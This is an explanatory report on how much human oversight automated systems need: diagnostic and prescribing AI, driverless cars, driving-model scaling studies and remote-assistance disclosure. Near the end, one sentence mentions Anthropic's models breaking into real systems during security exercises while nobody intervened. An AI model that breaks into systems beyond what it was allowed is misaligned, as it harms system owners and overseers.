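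The evidence for training is less direct. Air France 447 shows what can happen without it, but one accident can't establish how much training would have helped. The colonoscopy studies suggest that regular unaided practice may not be enough. The doctors in Okumura's study maintained their detection rate while half of the rooms had no AI, but the Polish doctors' rate fell even though they also worked without AI on many days.

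Employers could also plant errors for a reviewer to find. Planting two a day would raise the number of errors the reviewer encounters in a year from 5 to 505. Bainbridge warned against deliberately making a computer fail more often, since operators would stop trusting it. Telling the reviewer afterwards which errors were planted might reduce this loss of trust.

The remaining option is for the system to send questions to a person, so that nobody has to watch it. Suppose the system that errs once in 10,000 decisions flags 1% of them as doubtful, including all of its errors. A reviewer who checks 200 flagged decisions a day will again see an error every half day, but will cover 20,000 decisions instead of 200. This is the idea behind remote assistance. Bainbridge considered people impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, so this arrangement also suits their strengths.

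Referring cases to a person works only if the system flags the right ones and the person answers correctly. A remote worker has already given a driverless car wrong advice about a school bus. There is also experimental evidence that people who only make decisions become less able to carry them out. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a simulated control task between people and a computer in various ways. While the automation worked, performance benefited most from having the computer carry out the actions, but when it failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. This matters little for a remote worker who never has to drive the car, but a great deal for a pilot who may suddenly have to fly the aircraft.

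## The view that the task should be narrowed until its situations can be foreseen

An airliner keeps its pilots because a flight may bring situations that the autopilot can't handle. Some engineers and regulators avoid this problem by starting with a much smaller task, one whose situations they can nearly all foresee. They let the machine do that task alone, leave everything else to people, and enlarge the task if that goes well. Waymo's taxis, for example, have nobody at the wheel but drive only in places the company has prepared for. The companies behind several medical products that make decisions without a doctor also take this approach.

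People who hold this view accept that new rare situations will always occur in the world. They argue that a designer only has to make them rare enough, or harmless enough, within the limits chosen for the task.

### Predictability and the cost of an error

*When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (Dhar, 2016) maps decisions on two axes, which can help with choosing such tasks. The horizontal axis is predictability, meaning how much better than random guessing the best current systems do. The vertical axis is how serious the consequences of an error are. An upward-sloping line, the automation frontier, separates the decisions people can leave to software from those they should keep. The more serious the consequences of an error, the more predictable a task has to be before software should do it alone.

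| Task | Predictability | Cost of an error | Position in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency trading | Slightly better than chance | Low | Software already decided alone |
| Filtering spam | Fairly high, with many errors | Low | Software already decided alone |
| Driving a car | Very high | Very high | Could cross the frontier as cars and liability laws improved |
| Predicting diabetes | Too low for the cost | High | Doctors still decided |

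The slope follows from the same arithmetic as the choice between acting and stopping in an unforeseen situation. If having a person decide costs an extra $5 and prevents the software's mistakes, software alone is cheaper when it makes a $50 mistake in fewer than one in ten decisions, or a $5 million mistake in fewer than one in a million. A trading program that barely beats chance can therefore run unattended, while a car that nearly always drives well may not be good enough to drive itself unsupervised.

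Dhar expected more data and better algorithms to make tasks more predictable. He thought edge cases were perhaps the biggest challenge, because nobody knows what a machine will do in a situation it has never encountered. The outcome could also be much worse than an ordinary error.

The map shows each task as a single point, but most tasks contain both easy and hard cases. A designer who can separate them may find a part that software can do alone, even if the task as a whole is on the wrong side of the frontier.

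### One disease and one kind of photograph

According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the US Food and Drug Administration approved IDx-DR in April 2018, the first autonomous diagnostic AI it had approved in any medical specialty. The software examines photographs of the back of the eye in people with diabetes, looking for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. This is a narrower decision than predicting who will develop diabetes, which Dhar had left to doctors two years earlier.

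*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes the study behind that decision. The study enrolled 900 people at primary care clinics who had diabetes but no history of the eye disease. The software had to decide only whether a patient had more than a mild form of the disease. Researchers compared the software's answers with those of a specialist reading centre, which graded more detailed images of the same patients' eyes.

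The software detected 87.2% of the patients with the disease, against a target of 85%, and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it, against a target of 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate may be below the target.

About 24% of the participants had the disease. Among 1,000 similar patients, the software would refer about 208 of the 238 who had it and miss the other 30. It would also refer about 71 patients unnecessarily. Roughly 4% of the patients it cleared would have the disease. These error rates would make for a poor final diagnosis, but the software only decides who should see a specialist, and many people with diabetes get no eye examination because specialists are scarce.

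The manufacturer has since reported that more than 1,000 clinics use the system, now called LumineticsCore. The company also accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. In Dhar's terms, this lowers the cost of an error for the clinic but not for the patient.

Later measurements of accuracy have varied. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* cites a Dutch study in which the system detected between 79% and 91% of cases, depending on how the researchers graded the disease. The trial could not get a usable image from about 4% of patients, and counting such patients can change the results a lot. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, which used an ophthalmologist's examination as the standard, every measure of accuracy fell when the researchers included patients without a usable image. The software cannot give a result for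 those patients, so a person must examine them.

### Signing off only the normal X-rays

Reading chest X-rays is a much broader task, since they can show dozens of conditions. The Lithuanian company Oxipit narrowed it by having software report only the X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* explains that the product, ChestLink, signs off these X-rays without a radiologist and sends all the others to the radiologists' worklist. ChestLink received European certification in 2022, and Sectra bought Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara received European clearance for software that does the same with mammograms, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*.

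In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested a commercial tool of this kind on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists had judged 429 of the X-rays normal, and the software cleared 120 of these, or 28%. It also cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, including one of the 617 with a critical abnormality. The hospitals' own radiology reports had missed about 28% of the abnormal X-rays and 6.5% of the critical ones.

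The software was therefore far more cautious than the radiologists, so the 120 normal X-rays it cleared made up only 7.8% of the total. Because the hospitals' patients were so ill, about one in 13 of the X-rays the software cleared was abnormal.

Other studies produced very different numbers, which Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, gathered in a review of 11 studies. The percentages here come from their counts for five of the studies and from Plesner and colleagues' results:

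| X-rays from | Share of all X-rays cleared | Share of abnormal X-rays missed | Share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 8.5% | 0.9% | 7.7% |
| British hospitals and general practices (3,887 X-rays) | 15.0% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| British hospitals and general practices (993 X-rays) | 39.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Russian population screening | 54.8% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
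| Visa screening in the United Arab Emirates | 71.5% | 3.8% | 0.08% |
| Indian population screening | 99.8% | 33% | 0.10% |

The last column can be misleading, as the Indian results show. The software missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, yet only one in a thousand of those it cleared was abnormal, because hardly anybody in that population had anything wrong. Even a program that cleared every X-ray would have been right 99.7% of the time.

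Vasilev and colleagues report that the software cleared an average of 42.3% of X-rays and consider it ready for clinical use, but their evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Vasilev also led the Russian study, the only large one carried out under real working conditions. The review reports that the software in that study raised no false alarms in more than half a million X-rays, which is hard to believe unless the researchers counted nearly everything it flagged as abnormal.

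Developers can make the software clear more X-rays by accepting lower confidence, but this leads to more misses. In a press release about a later study, RSNA, a radiological society, quoted Plesner as saying that software could have reported more than 20% of all chest X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than current practice. But the kind of error matters too. HCPLive, a medical news site, reported that 2.2% of the software's results in that study were critical misses, compared with 1.1% for radiologists. Plesner said this was probably because radiologists take the patient's situation into account and the software doesn't.

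### Acne treatment in Utah

In October 2026, Utah applied the narrow approach to treatment. Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues first prescriptions for acne, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can prescribe only topical treatments, and its patients are adults with mild to moderate acne. They scan their faces with a phone and answer questions about their medical history, and the app calculates a severity score. Severe or complex cases go to a doctor, according to Sunil (2026) in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

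Physicians gradually withdraw in three stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes:

| Patients | Minimum duration | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 4 weeks | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| Up to 500 | 8 weeks | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
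| All later patients | – | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

Physicians are in the loop for the first 100 patients. After that, they can only correct a prescription that the patient may already be using. To reach each new stage, the company needs 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

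### What 100 cases without an error can show

Suppose that the AI makes a certain kind of error at a true rate p. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no such error in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call it the rule of three. Kalra and Paddock used the same calculation to get their figure of 275 million miles without a death.

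| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 1 in 33 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1 in 167 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1 in 3,333 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 |

A perfect record with 500 patients would thus be compatible with serious injury to one patient in 167, which would be unacceptable for an acne cream. The stages can reveal an AI that often makes mistakes, but they can't show that serious harm is rare, so the argument for safety rests mainly on the choice of task. Nolla calls acne treatment "well understood, low risk", and a topical treatment can usually do only limited damage even if the AI chooses badly.

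The pilot also requires only 95% agreement, so physicians could disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions. The true rate of disagreement could then be as high as about 10%. Some disagreements will be harmless, since two good doctors may choose different creams.

Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, told the broadcaster KSL for *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that Nolla also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. In the article, he doesn't say how many errors the system made in those tests. Even a perfect result would apply only to patients who resemble the test cases.

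Monthly sampling is a weak safeguard against errors that patients don't notice. If the AI made five such errors in a month, a 10% sample would have a 59% chance of including none of them.

Fadul hopes to lower the minimum age to 13 and sees promise in treating urinary infections and influenza. The original 500 patients provide little evidence about the patients each extension would add, so the count should restart each time. An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, restarts the count for each class of drug. Physicians must check the first 250 renewals in each class, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without an error give an upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate for that class.

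### Waymo and Tesla

Waymo limited where its cars drive and removed the human driver. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving, which customers can use on almost any road as long as they supervise it. To replace more human drivers, Waymo has to add places, while Tesla has to remove the need for supervision.

In August 2026, Waymo published a list of lessons from its driverless miles, in which Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of AI foundations, called improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone "a false summit". Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, read this as a criticism of Tesla, which the list didn't name. Waymo argues that neither simulation nor supervised driving can replace what a system learns once it has no human backup. When a supervising driver takes the wheel, the developer can't find out whether the car would have recovered by itself.

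The best argument for Tesla's route is breadth. Its customers drive on all kinds of roads, at their own expense, and Tesla trains its system on data from their cars. This should reduce distribution shift, because the company doesn't have to guess how well a system trained in a few cities will work elsewhere. Each time a driver takes over, Tesla also gets evidence of what the system may handle badly. And a car that can go almost anywhere has fewer geographical limits to cross by accident.

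Waymo's approach has better evidence so far, since its driverless taxis already serve many cities, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. As of August 2026, Tesla's customers were still legally responsible for their cars and had to do the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge considered people bad at. Tesla's approach may still work, but a record of supervised driving can't establish how well the car would drive alone, because it reflects the driver's skill as well as the software's.

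### What stays outside the boundary

Narrow tasks often depend on information outside them. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss. Software may correctly report the smoker's X-ray as normal, but the patient may still need a CT scan. "Normal" also has no agreed definition, because an X-ray that is unremarkable for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease could be worrying for a young patient.

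Prescription renewals raise the same problem. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the renewal pilot. The campaign group Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that renewals aren't a low-risk administrative task, since the patient's condition may have changed or a new drug may interact with the old one. In effect, the group argues that the state defined the task by its paperwork, although the risk depends on the patient.

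Someone or something also has to recognise which cases fall inside the boundary. In the acne pilot, the app does much of this itself, because its severity score helps determine whether it may treat the patient.

The cases left to people are harder on average. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists who rarely see a normal X-ray may tire faster and lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees may never acquire it. How serious this is depends on how much the software clears. In the Danish hospitals, the share of radiologists' X-rays that were abnormal would have risen only from 72% to 78%, compared with a rise from 50% to 83% in the smaller British study. Hospitals could mix some cleared X-rays back into the radiologists' lists, which would also let them check the software's work.

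British hospitals can't yet try this, because British law requires a human to sign off every report. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology, but only 5% supported letting it work autonomously. Even if the law changed, radiologists using a tool as cautious as the one in the Danish study would still have to read more than nine in ten of their X-rays.

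## How fast the need for human help falls as data and computing power grow

Radiologists who use a cautious AI tool still read most of their X-rays, and driverless taxis still call remote workers for help. The need for this human work may shrink as developers gather more data and buy more computing power. A company needs to know how fast it would shrink to decide how many people to employ, or whether it can ever do without them.

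The most careful measurements come from two driving studies that researchers at Waymo and NVIDIA published in 2025. Both teams trained many versions of a simple model and found that more data and larger models improved predictions, with diminishing returns. In simulated driving, however, Waymo's models kept improving with scale, while NVIDIA's soon stopped improving.

### Waymo's 84 models

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used about 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. They cut the recordings into 30-second segments and took about nine overlapping training examples from each. In each example, the model received five seconds of history and predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. Its input was a processed description of the scene rather than camera images. The description listed lanes,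 traffic lights, and the position, heading, speed and size of each nearby road user.

The researchers trained 84 models with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, on seven different budgets of computing power. A fixed budget forces a choice, because a larger model can train on fewer examples. For each budget, they looked for the model size with the lowest loss, a number that is high when the model gave little probability to what the road users actually did. They described the loss with this formula:

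L(N, D) = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the results. A larger model shrinks A ÷ N^α, and more examples shrink B ÷ D^β. E remains no matter how large N and D become, because nobody can fully predict what another driver will do.

For a budget of computing power C, the best choices grew as

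N ∝ C^0.63 and D ∝ C^0.44

A company with 100 times the computing power should therefore make its model about 18 times larger and train it on about 7.6 times as many examples.

With the same computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a great many examples to learn the less common kinds. They also found that other road users are an easy source of more examples. A model learned about as much from ten miles of watching them as from two or three miles of the Waymo car's own driving. But Waymo's cars recorded all of those miles, so footage from other sources might be less useful.

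### What counted as a failure

For the closed-loop test, the researchers briefly trained each model to follow a route, then let it drive in a simulator for 30 seconds at a time. Some other road users repeated their recorded movements, while others were simulated and could react. The car failed a scenario if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. They also adjusted the models to be about equally assertive, so that no model could do well just by being timid.

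This definition is useful for estimating the need for help because a car that stops for no good reason counts as failing, and it might well call a remote worker. But a car that safely gets well ahead of where the human driver was also counts as failing.

The number of failures fell with the computing power spent on training, roughly as

failures = a × C^b + K

where b is negative and K is a floor. An invented example illustrates why the floor matters so much. Suppose that a car fails 10 scenarios in 1,000, and that each tenfold increase in computing power halves the failures above the floor:

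| Computing power | Failures per 1,000 scenarios if the floor is 2 | Failures per 1,000 scenarios if there is no floor |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 10 | 10 |
| 10 times | 6 | 5 |
| 100 times | 4 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 times | 3 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 times | 2.5 | 0.6 |

After a tenfold increase, it is hard to tell whether the need for human help will keep falling or level off at a floor. If there is a floor, a company that had assumed there wasn't one would have about a quarter of the staff it needed after a 10,000-fold increase.

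The largest computing budget in Waymo's study was only a little more than a hundred times the smallest. Baniodeh and colleagues say that this range is too narrow to establish that closed-loop failures follow a power law. Waymo's own summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, goes further and presents the result as a sign that "real-world AV performance can be improved by increasing training data and compute". That is plausible, but the models in the study drove only in a simulator.

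The floor may also be lower than it looks. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that it comes mainly from the limited dataset, the overlap between examples and the simplified description of the scene. If the description gives only a police officer's position, heading, speed and size, no amount of training will teach the model to obey the officer's hand signals. Developers could lower the part of the floor caused by simplified descriptions by giving the model better input.

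### NVIDIA's diminishing returns

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) started from camera images instead. Their model predicted a car's path for the next three seconds from the front camera's view, the car's speed and acceleration, and its next manoeuvre, such as a turn. The researchers trained it on ten datasets, each twice the size of the one before, from 16 hours of driving to 8,192. They tested it in places that were not in the training data.

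Their main measure was the distance between where the model expected the car to be after three seconds and where the human driver actually took it. With 8,192 hours of training data, this error averaged 0.91 metres. The whole series fitted the curve

relative error = 0.543 + 1.358 × hours^−0.396

where 1 is the error with 16 hours of data. Naumann and colleagues used the curve to project how much more driving they would need:

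| Further reduction in error | Additional driving data |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 4,000 hours |
| 3% | About 29,000 hours |
| 5% | About 273,000 hours |

At 8,192 hours the curve gives a relative error of 0.581. Its floor is 0.543, so even unlimited data would reduce the error by less than 7%. The projections may also be optimistic. A curve fitted only to the datasets of up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough for an accuracy that actually took 8,192.

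Part of this floor comes from the model's small size. In Waymo's formula, the term A ÷ N^α depends on model size, N, so adding data alone doesn't reduce it. Naumann and colleagues tested this by enlarging their model from 18.4 million to 31.5 million parameters. The larger model matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours of data, 63% less than the smaller model used. For lane changes, it needed 78% less. A company that collected more data but kept the same small model would waste much of that data.

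The closed-loop results were much worse. The researchers tested their models on two simulated highways with little traffic and measured how far the car drove before it left the road. The distance grew until the training data reached 256 hours, then levelled off at around one kilometre, even though the open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. Enlarging the part of the model that plans the path didn't help, and neither did altering the training images to look more like the simulator's.

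### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in nearly everything except their general method:

| | Waymo | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Up to 447,000 hours | 16 to 8,192 hours |
| Input | A description of the scene over the past five seconds | The current camera view, speed, acceleration and next manoeuvre |
| Prediction | 11 seconds ahead, for eight road users | Three seconds ahead, for the car itself |
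| Closed-loop test | 30-second scenarios, chosen to be interesting and varied | Two highways with little traffic |
| Failure | A collision, or far more or less progress than the human driver | Leaving the road |
| Closed-loop result | Failures kept falling, towards a floor | No improvement after 256 hours |

Naumann and colleagues attribute their early plateau partly to situations missing from the model's training data. Competent drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of them contain few examples of a car recovering from the edge, and the model's small errors compound. Another thousand hours of these recordings mostly adds more driving in the middle of the lane. The researchers suggest adding examples of recovery, or training the model in closed loop, as Cornelisse and colleagues did with self-play, so that its training includes the results of its own mistakes.

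Waymo's models also learned by imitating people, so this can't be the whole explanation. Their input probably protected them, because a description that lists the exact position of each lane is still accurate when the car is off-centre, whereas a simulated camera view from the edge of the lane is unfamiliar in both angle and graphics. At each step, Waymo's researchers also drew 128 possible plans from the model and chose one typical of the rest, which would tend to discard an occasional odd plan. The shorter test may also have helped. A car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour takes 36 seconds to cover one kilometre, so some of the NVIDIA cars would have passed a 30-second test.

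Earlier researchers found that better predictions didn't lead to better driving. Baniodeh and colleagues attribute this to comparing models of different designs, which mixed any effect of scale with the effects of design. But this doesn't explain the NVIDIA result, since Naumann and colleagues kept the design fixed while they added data.

Waymo's result is probably the better guide to a commercial taxi service, whose cars have detailed maps and several kinds of sensor. The NVIDIA result is a good reason not to infer from falling prediction errors alone that cars will need less help. Both studies measured average performance on imitation tasks with no person on call, so their results don't show how often a car would have needed help.

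### Disengagements, and why they mislead

For years, the nearest thing to such a count on real roads was California's record of disengagements, when a safety driver takes control of a test car because of a technical failure or some other concern. Since 2014, California has required companies with testing permits to report them every year. Claims Journal (2020) called the reports the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public, although the companies questioned their value.

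Waymo's early figures seem to show steady progress. They come from The Robot Report for 2016 and 2017, Automotive Fleet for 2018, and the website techyes for 2020 and 2021.

| Year | Miles per Waymo disengagement |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 5,596 |
| 2018 | About 11,000 |
| 2020 | About 30,000 |
| 2021 | About 7,900 |

Between 2016 and 2020, the distance Waymo's cars drove between disengagements grew about sixfold. It then fell by almost three quarters in a single year, which Waymo put down to introducing a new vehicle. Another developer, Nuro, went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, according to the campaign group Consumer Watchdog. Nuro's software may have got worse, or the company may have moved its tests to harder roads or newer equipment, but the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

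Companies also use different criteria for what to report, which is why Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements "a messy statistic". A nervous safety driver disengages the system more often than a relaxed one in the same car. Some disengagements also have little to do with foresight. Hardware problems caused 13 of Waymo's 63 disengagements in 2017, and more driving data would not have prevented them.

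The biggest problem with the disengagement record is that it leaves out the cars that matter most, those good enough for commercial service. According to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), companies don't have to report disengagements for cars that operate under a deployment permit, the kind a commercial service uses. As systems move into commercial service, less mature vehicles make up more of the record. Waymo reported about 3.3 million test miles in California for 2025, less than its driverless fleet was covering in one week by February 2026.

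Total test miles also vary widely from year to year. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reported about 4.5 million test miles for all companies, half as many as the year before, and the next total was back above 9 million. The department warns that the reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

California has now abandoned the measure. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announced new rules in April 2026. According to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, companies must instead report system failures, hard braking and immobilisations, where a car gets stuck. Immobilisations are more closely related to the need for human help, and the department's proposal covered them in commercial driverless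 service as well as in testing. But a car that asks a remote worker for help and drives on ten seconds later hasn't obviously got stuck, and the measures the department proposed in February didn't include requests for remote help.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one person for every 43 cars. Each week, the fleet drove more than four million miles and gave more than 400,000 rides.

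Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so each hour of their time supports about 340 miles of driving. To turn this into a rate of requests, one would have to know how long a request takes and how busy the assistants are. Waymo says only that an interaction typically lasts seconds. The possibilities are very wide:

| Share of time assistants are busy | Time per request | Miles per request | Requests per ride |
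|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | 6 | Nearly 2 |
| 50% | 2 minutes | 23 | About 1 in 2 rides |
| 10% | 30 seconds | 28 | About 1 in 3 rides |
| 10% | 2 minutes | 113 | About 1 in 11 rides |

The same 70 people could therefore be answering a request every few miles or one every hundred miles. The company may also need spare staff for busy periods, because requests can back up when many cars need help at once, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. The 70 also do work other than helping cars drive. Remote assistants check whether a car is clean, and a specialist team deals with collisions and the police.

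One person can't drive 43 cars, so the ratio shows that Waymo hasn't simply moved its drivers to an office. But a single ratio isn't enough to show a trend. Waymo's fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 cars by August 2026, and a count of remote assistants from the same month would have been a useful second data point.

### Seven companies that would not say

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their vehicles use remote assistance, per mile or per trip, and how often the remote human's input changes what the vehicle does. His office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies refused to give the frequency.

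Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, wrote only that the frequency of requests for human help varies (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo replied that improvements to its system had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, that it expected further reductions, and that requests do not grow one for one with mileage. These statements fit the missing-mass calculation for a growing fleet, but they would also fit a much faster or slower decline, and Waymo withheld the numbers as trade secrets.

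Waymo added that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before a person answers. If so, the cars need people far less often than they request help, because a request made as a precaution and then resolved by the car doesn't require a person.

Motional gave the most specific figure. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6%, after the company improved how its cars change lanes and avoid obstacles. This is good evidence that developers can nearly eliminate a common reason for calling a person. However, both percentages are shares of all interactions, so they don't establish how much the total fell. If Motional had 100 interactions over some distance in 2022, about 90 of them would have involved these obstacles. If the other ten kept occurring at the same rate, the total over that distance would now be about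 11, a ninefold improvement. If the total were still 100, about 94 would now have other causes.

May Mobility objected that companies don't measure remote assistance in a standard way, so the numbers "aren't comparable and could be misleading". For example, Tesla's remote staff can, as a last resort, drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, while Aurora's can only offer information and advice, so one session of each is not the same amount of help. This is a reason not to rank companies, but a company could still report its own rate over several years.

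### Robots that learn from being rescued

Robotics researchers are more open about how much help their machines need. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several robots work at once. When a program detects that a robot is failing, the robot joins a queue for help. A free operator takes over the robot at the front of the queue, and the correction becomes training data. The researchers compared ARMADA with Sirius, an earlier system that needs a person to watch each robot all the time.

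The researchers used four tasks: pouring marbles into a bowl, hanging a mug on a holder, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. The robots started with 50 human demonstrations of each task. They then made three rounds of attempts, and the researchers retrained them after each of the first two.

Between the first round and the last, ARMADA's intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points and that of Sirius by 8.8. ARMADA had needed more help than Sirius in the first round, so its larger drop doesn't mean that its robots ended up needing less than half as much help. One reason for the greater need at first is that when a robot spoils the scene, for example by knocking over a cup of marbles, it moves back to an earlier position while a person tidies up. This takes more human effort initially but produces better examples of recovery. ARMADA's success rate rose by 25.9 percentage points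 on average, more than four times the improvement with Sirius.

The remaining failures were mostly perception errors, such as misjudging how far a mug had rotated. Yu and colleagues doubt that human corrections can fully fix these, since demonstrating the right movement doesn't help a robot that can't tell where the handle is. The suspected floor in the Waymo study is similar, since lowering it might take better input rather than more examples.

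In another test, three robots folding towels in parallel collected more than twice as many human corrections in 20 minutes as one robot did. The researchers count this as a benefit because the robots learned faster, but an employer would also have to pay for the extra corrections.

### Help that recurs in every run

Whether the need for help approaches zero depends partly on why people step in. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) records why people intervened while a software agent studied how zinc atoms move to the surface of copper-zinc catalysts and wrote a paper on the results. Over several weeks, the agent made 13,679 tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file. People intervened 16 times, or about once every 855 calls.

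| Kind of intervention | Number | Expected to recur in each project? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the research question | 1 | Yes |
| Changing the goal | 2 | Yes |
| Approving a decision | 9 | Yes |
| Correcting a technical problem | 3 | No |
| Imposing a rule about method | 1 | No |

The researchers turned each of the last four interventions into a reusable instruction. For example, one simulation kept restarting from a damaged file and crashing, while the computer still looked busy. After the diagnosis, the agent had a standing rule for resuming such jobs safely. None of the four problems came back during the project.

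If the instructions also work in later projects, and no new technical problems arise, the average number of interventions over k projects is

12 + 4 ÷ k

That is an average of 16 interventions per project for one project, 12.4 for ten and 12.04 for a hundred, so experience would remove at most a quarter of them. Fei and colleagues ran only one project, so they haven't tested whether the instructions carry over to others. If rare problems never run out, a new project would also bring some new ones.

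The 12 recurring interventions may not be as permanent as the researchers suggest. In one of the nine approvals, a person agreed to use the same density of calculation points in every simulation and to make this a standing check. A later project could presumably reuse that check as easily as it reuses a repair. Other approvals, such as extending the study to a different range of alloys, depended on results that nobody had at the start.

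The approvals also differ from a driverless car's call for help, because the researchers designed the agent to stop at certain decisions. More data or computing power won't reduce the number of approvals people insist on giving. That number will fall only if the people in charge decide they no longer want to be asked, as in the later stages of Utah's acne pilot.

A low number of interventions doesn't prove that an agent needs little help, because the number is informative only if somebody was in a position to intervene and knew when to do it. For example, nobody stepped in when Anthropic's models broke into real systems during their security exercises.

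### What companies would have to disclose

Driverless car companies could answer most of the question of how fast the need for human help is falling by publishing a fairly short table. For each month and city, a company would report its driverless miles, the number of requests for help its cars made, how many of those a person answered before the car had resolved them, and how many answers changed what the car did. The last number comes closest to measuring the need for a human in the loop. Total minutes of human attention would help readers compare companies, because a minute of work is much the same at every company.

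Even two figures from one company would narrow the range of possibilities a great deal. If the rate of calls falls as a power of total mileage, then

calls per mile ∝ (total miles)^−s

and a larger s means a faster decline. Waymo's total driverless mileage grew about fivefold between the end of 2024 and June 2026. If its calls per mile fell by 55% over that time, s is about 0.5, and the company can halve the rate again by quadrupling its total mileage. If they fell by only 20%, s is about 0.14, and the next halving would take roughly 150 times the mileage.

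Detecting a floor in the rate of calls for human help would take a longer series from the same cities, since expansion into new places could raise the average rate even while every older city improved. Companies could also record whether each call involved a kind of problem they had already tried to fix. If most calls are about new problems, more data should help as long as the world doesn't change too quickly. The cause of recurring problems is more likely to be the sensors, the model's design or a rule that requires a person's approval.

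A company could publish its rate of calls for human help as a percentage of the rate in a starting year, which would show the trend without revealing the level. Waymo might still refuse, because it objects to giving competitors any insight into its engineering progress. In that case, a regulator could collect the figures in confidence and publish a combined trend for the industry. The regulator would also need to publish immobilisations and crashes, since a company can also reduce calls by programming its cars to call for help less often.

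## Whether a system can tell when it needs a human

A car that calls for help less often is an improvement only if the calls it no longer makes were unnecessary. A machine that handles most cases and sends the rest to a person must sort them correctly. If a car classifies an unfamiliar situation as familiar, it drives on without alerting the remote worker. MYCIN's cholera advice failed in the same way, because nothing in the advice prompted the physician to take over.

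### Chow's rule

The basic rule for sorting cases comes from C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters. Chow derived it in 1957 and analysed it further in a 1970 paper, reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Under this rule, a machine that is unsure of a character rejects it and leaves it for "rescan or manual inspection". Chow noted that a machine usually rejects more characters than the number of errors it avoids, because it would have read some of them correctly.

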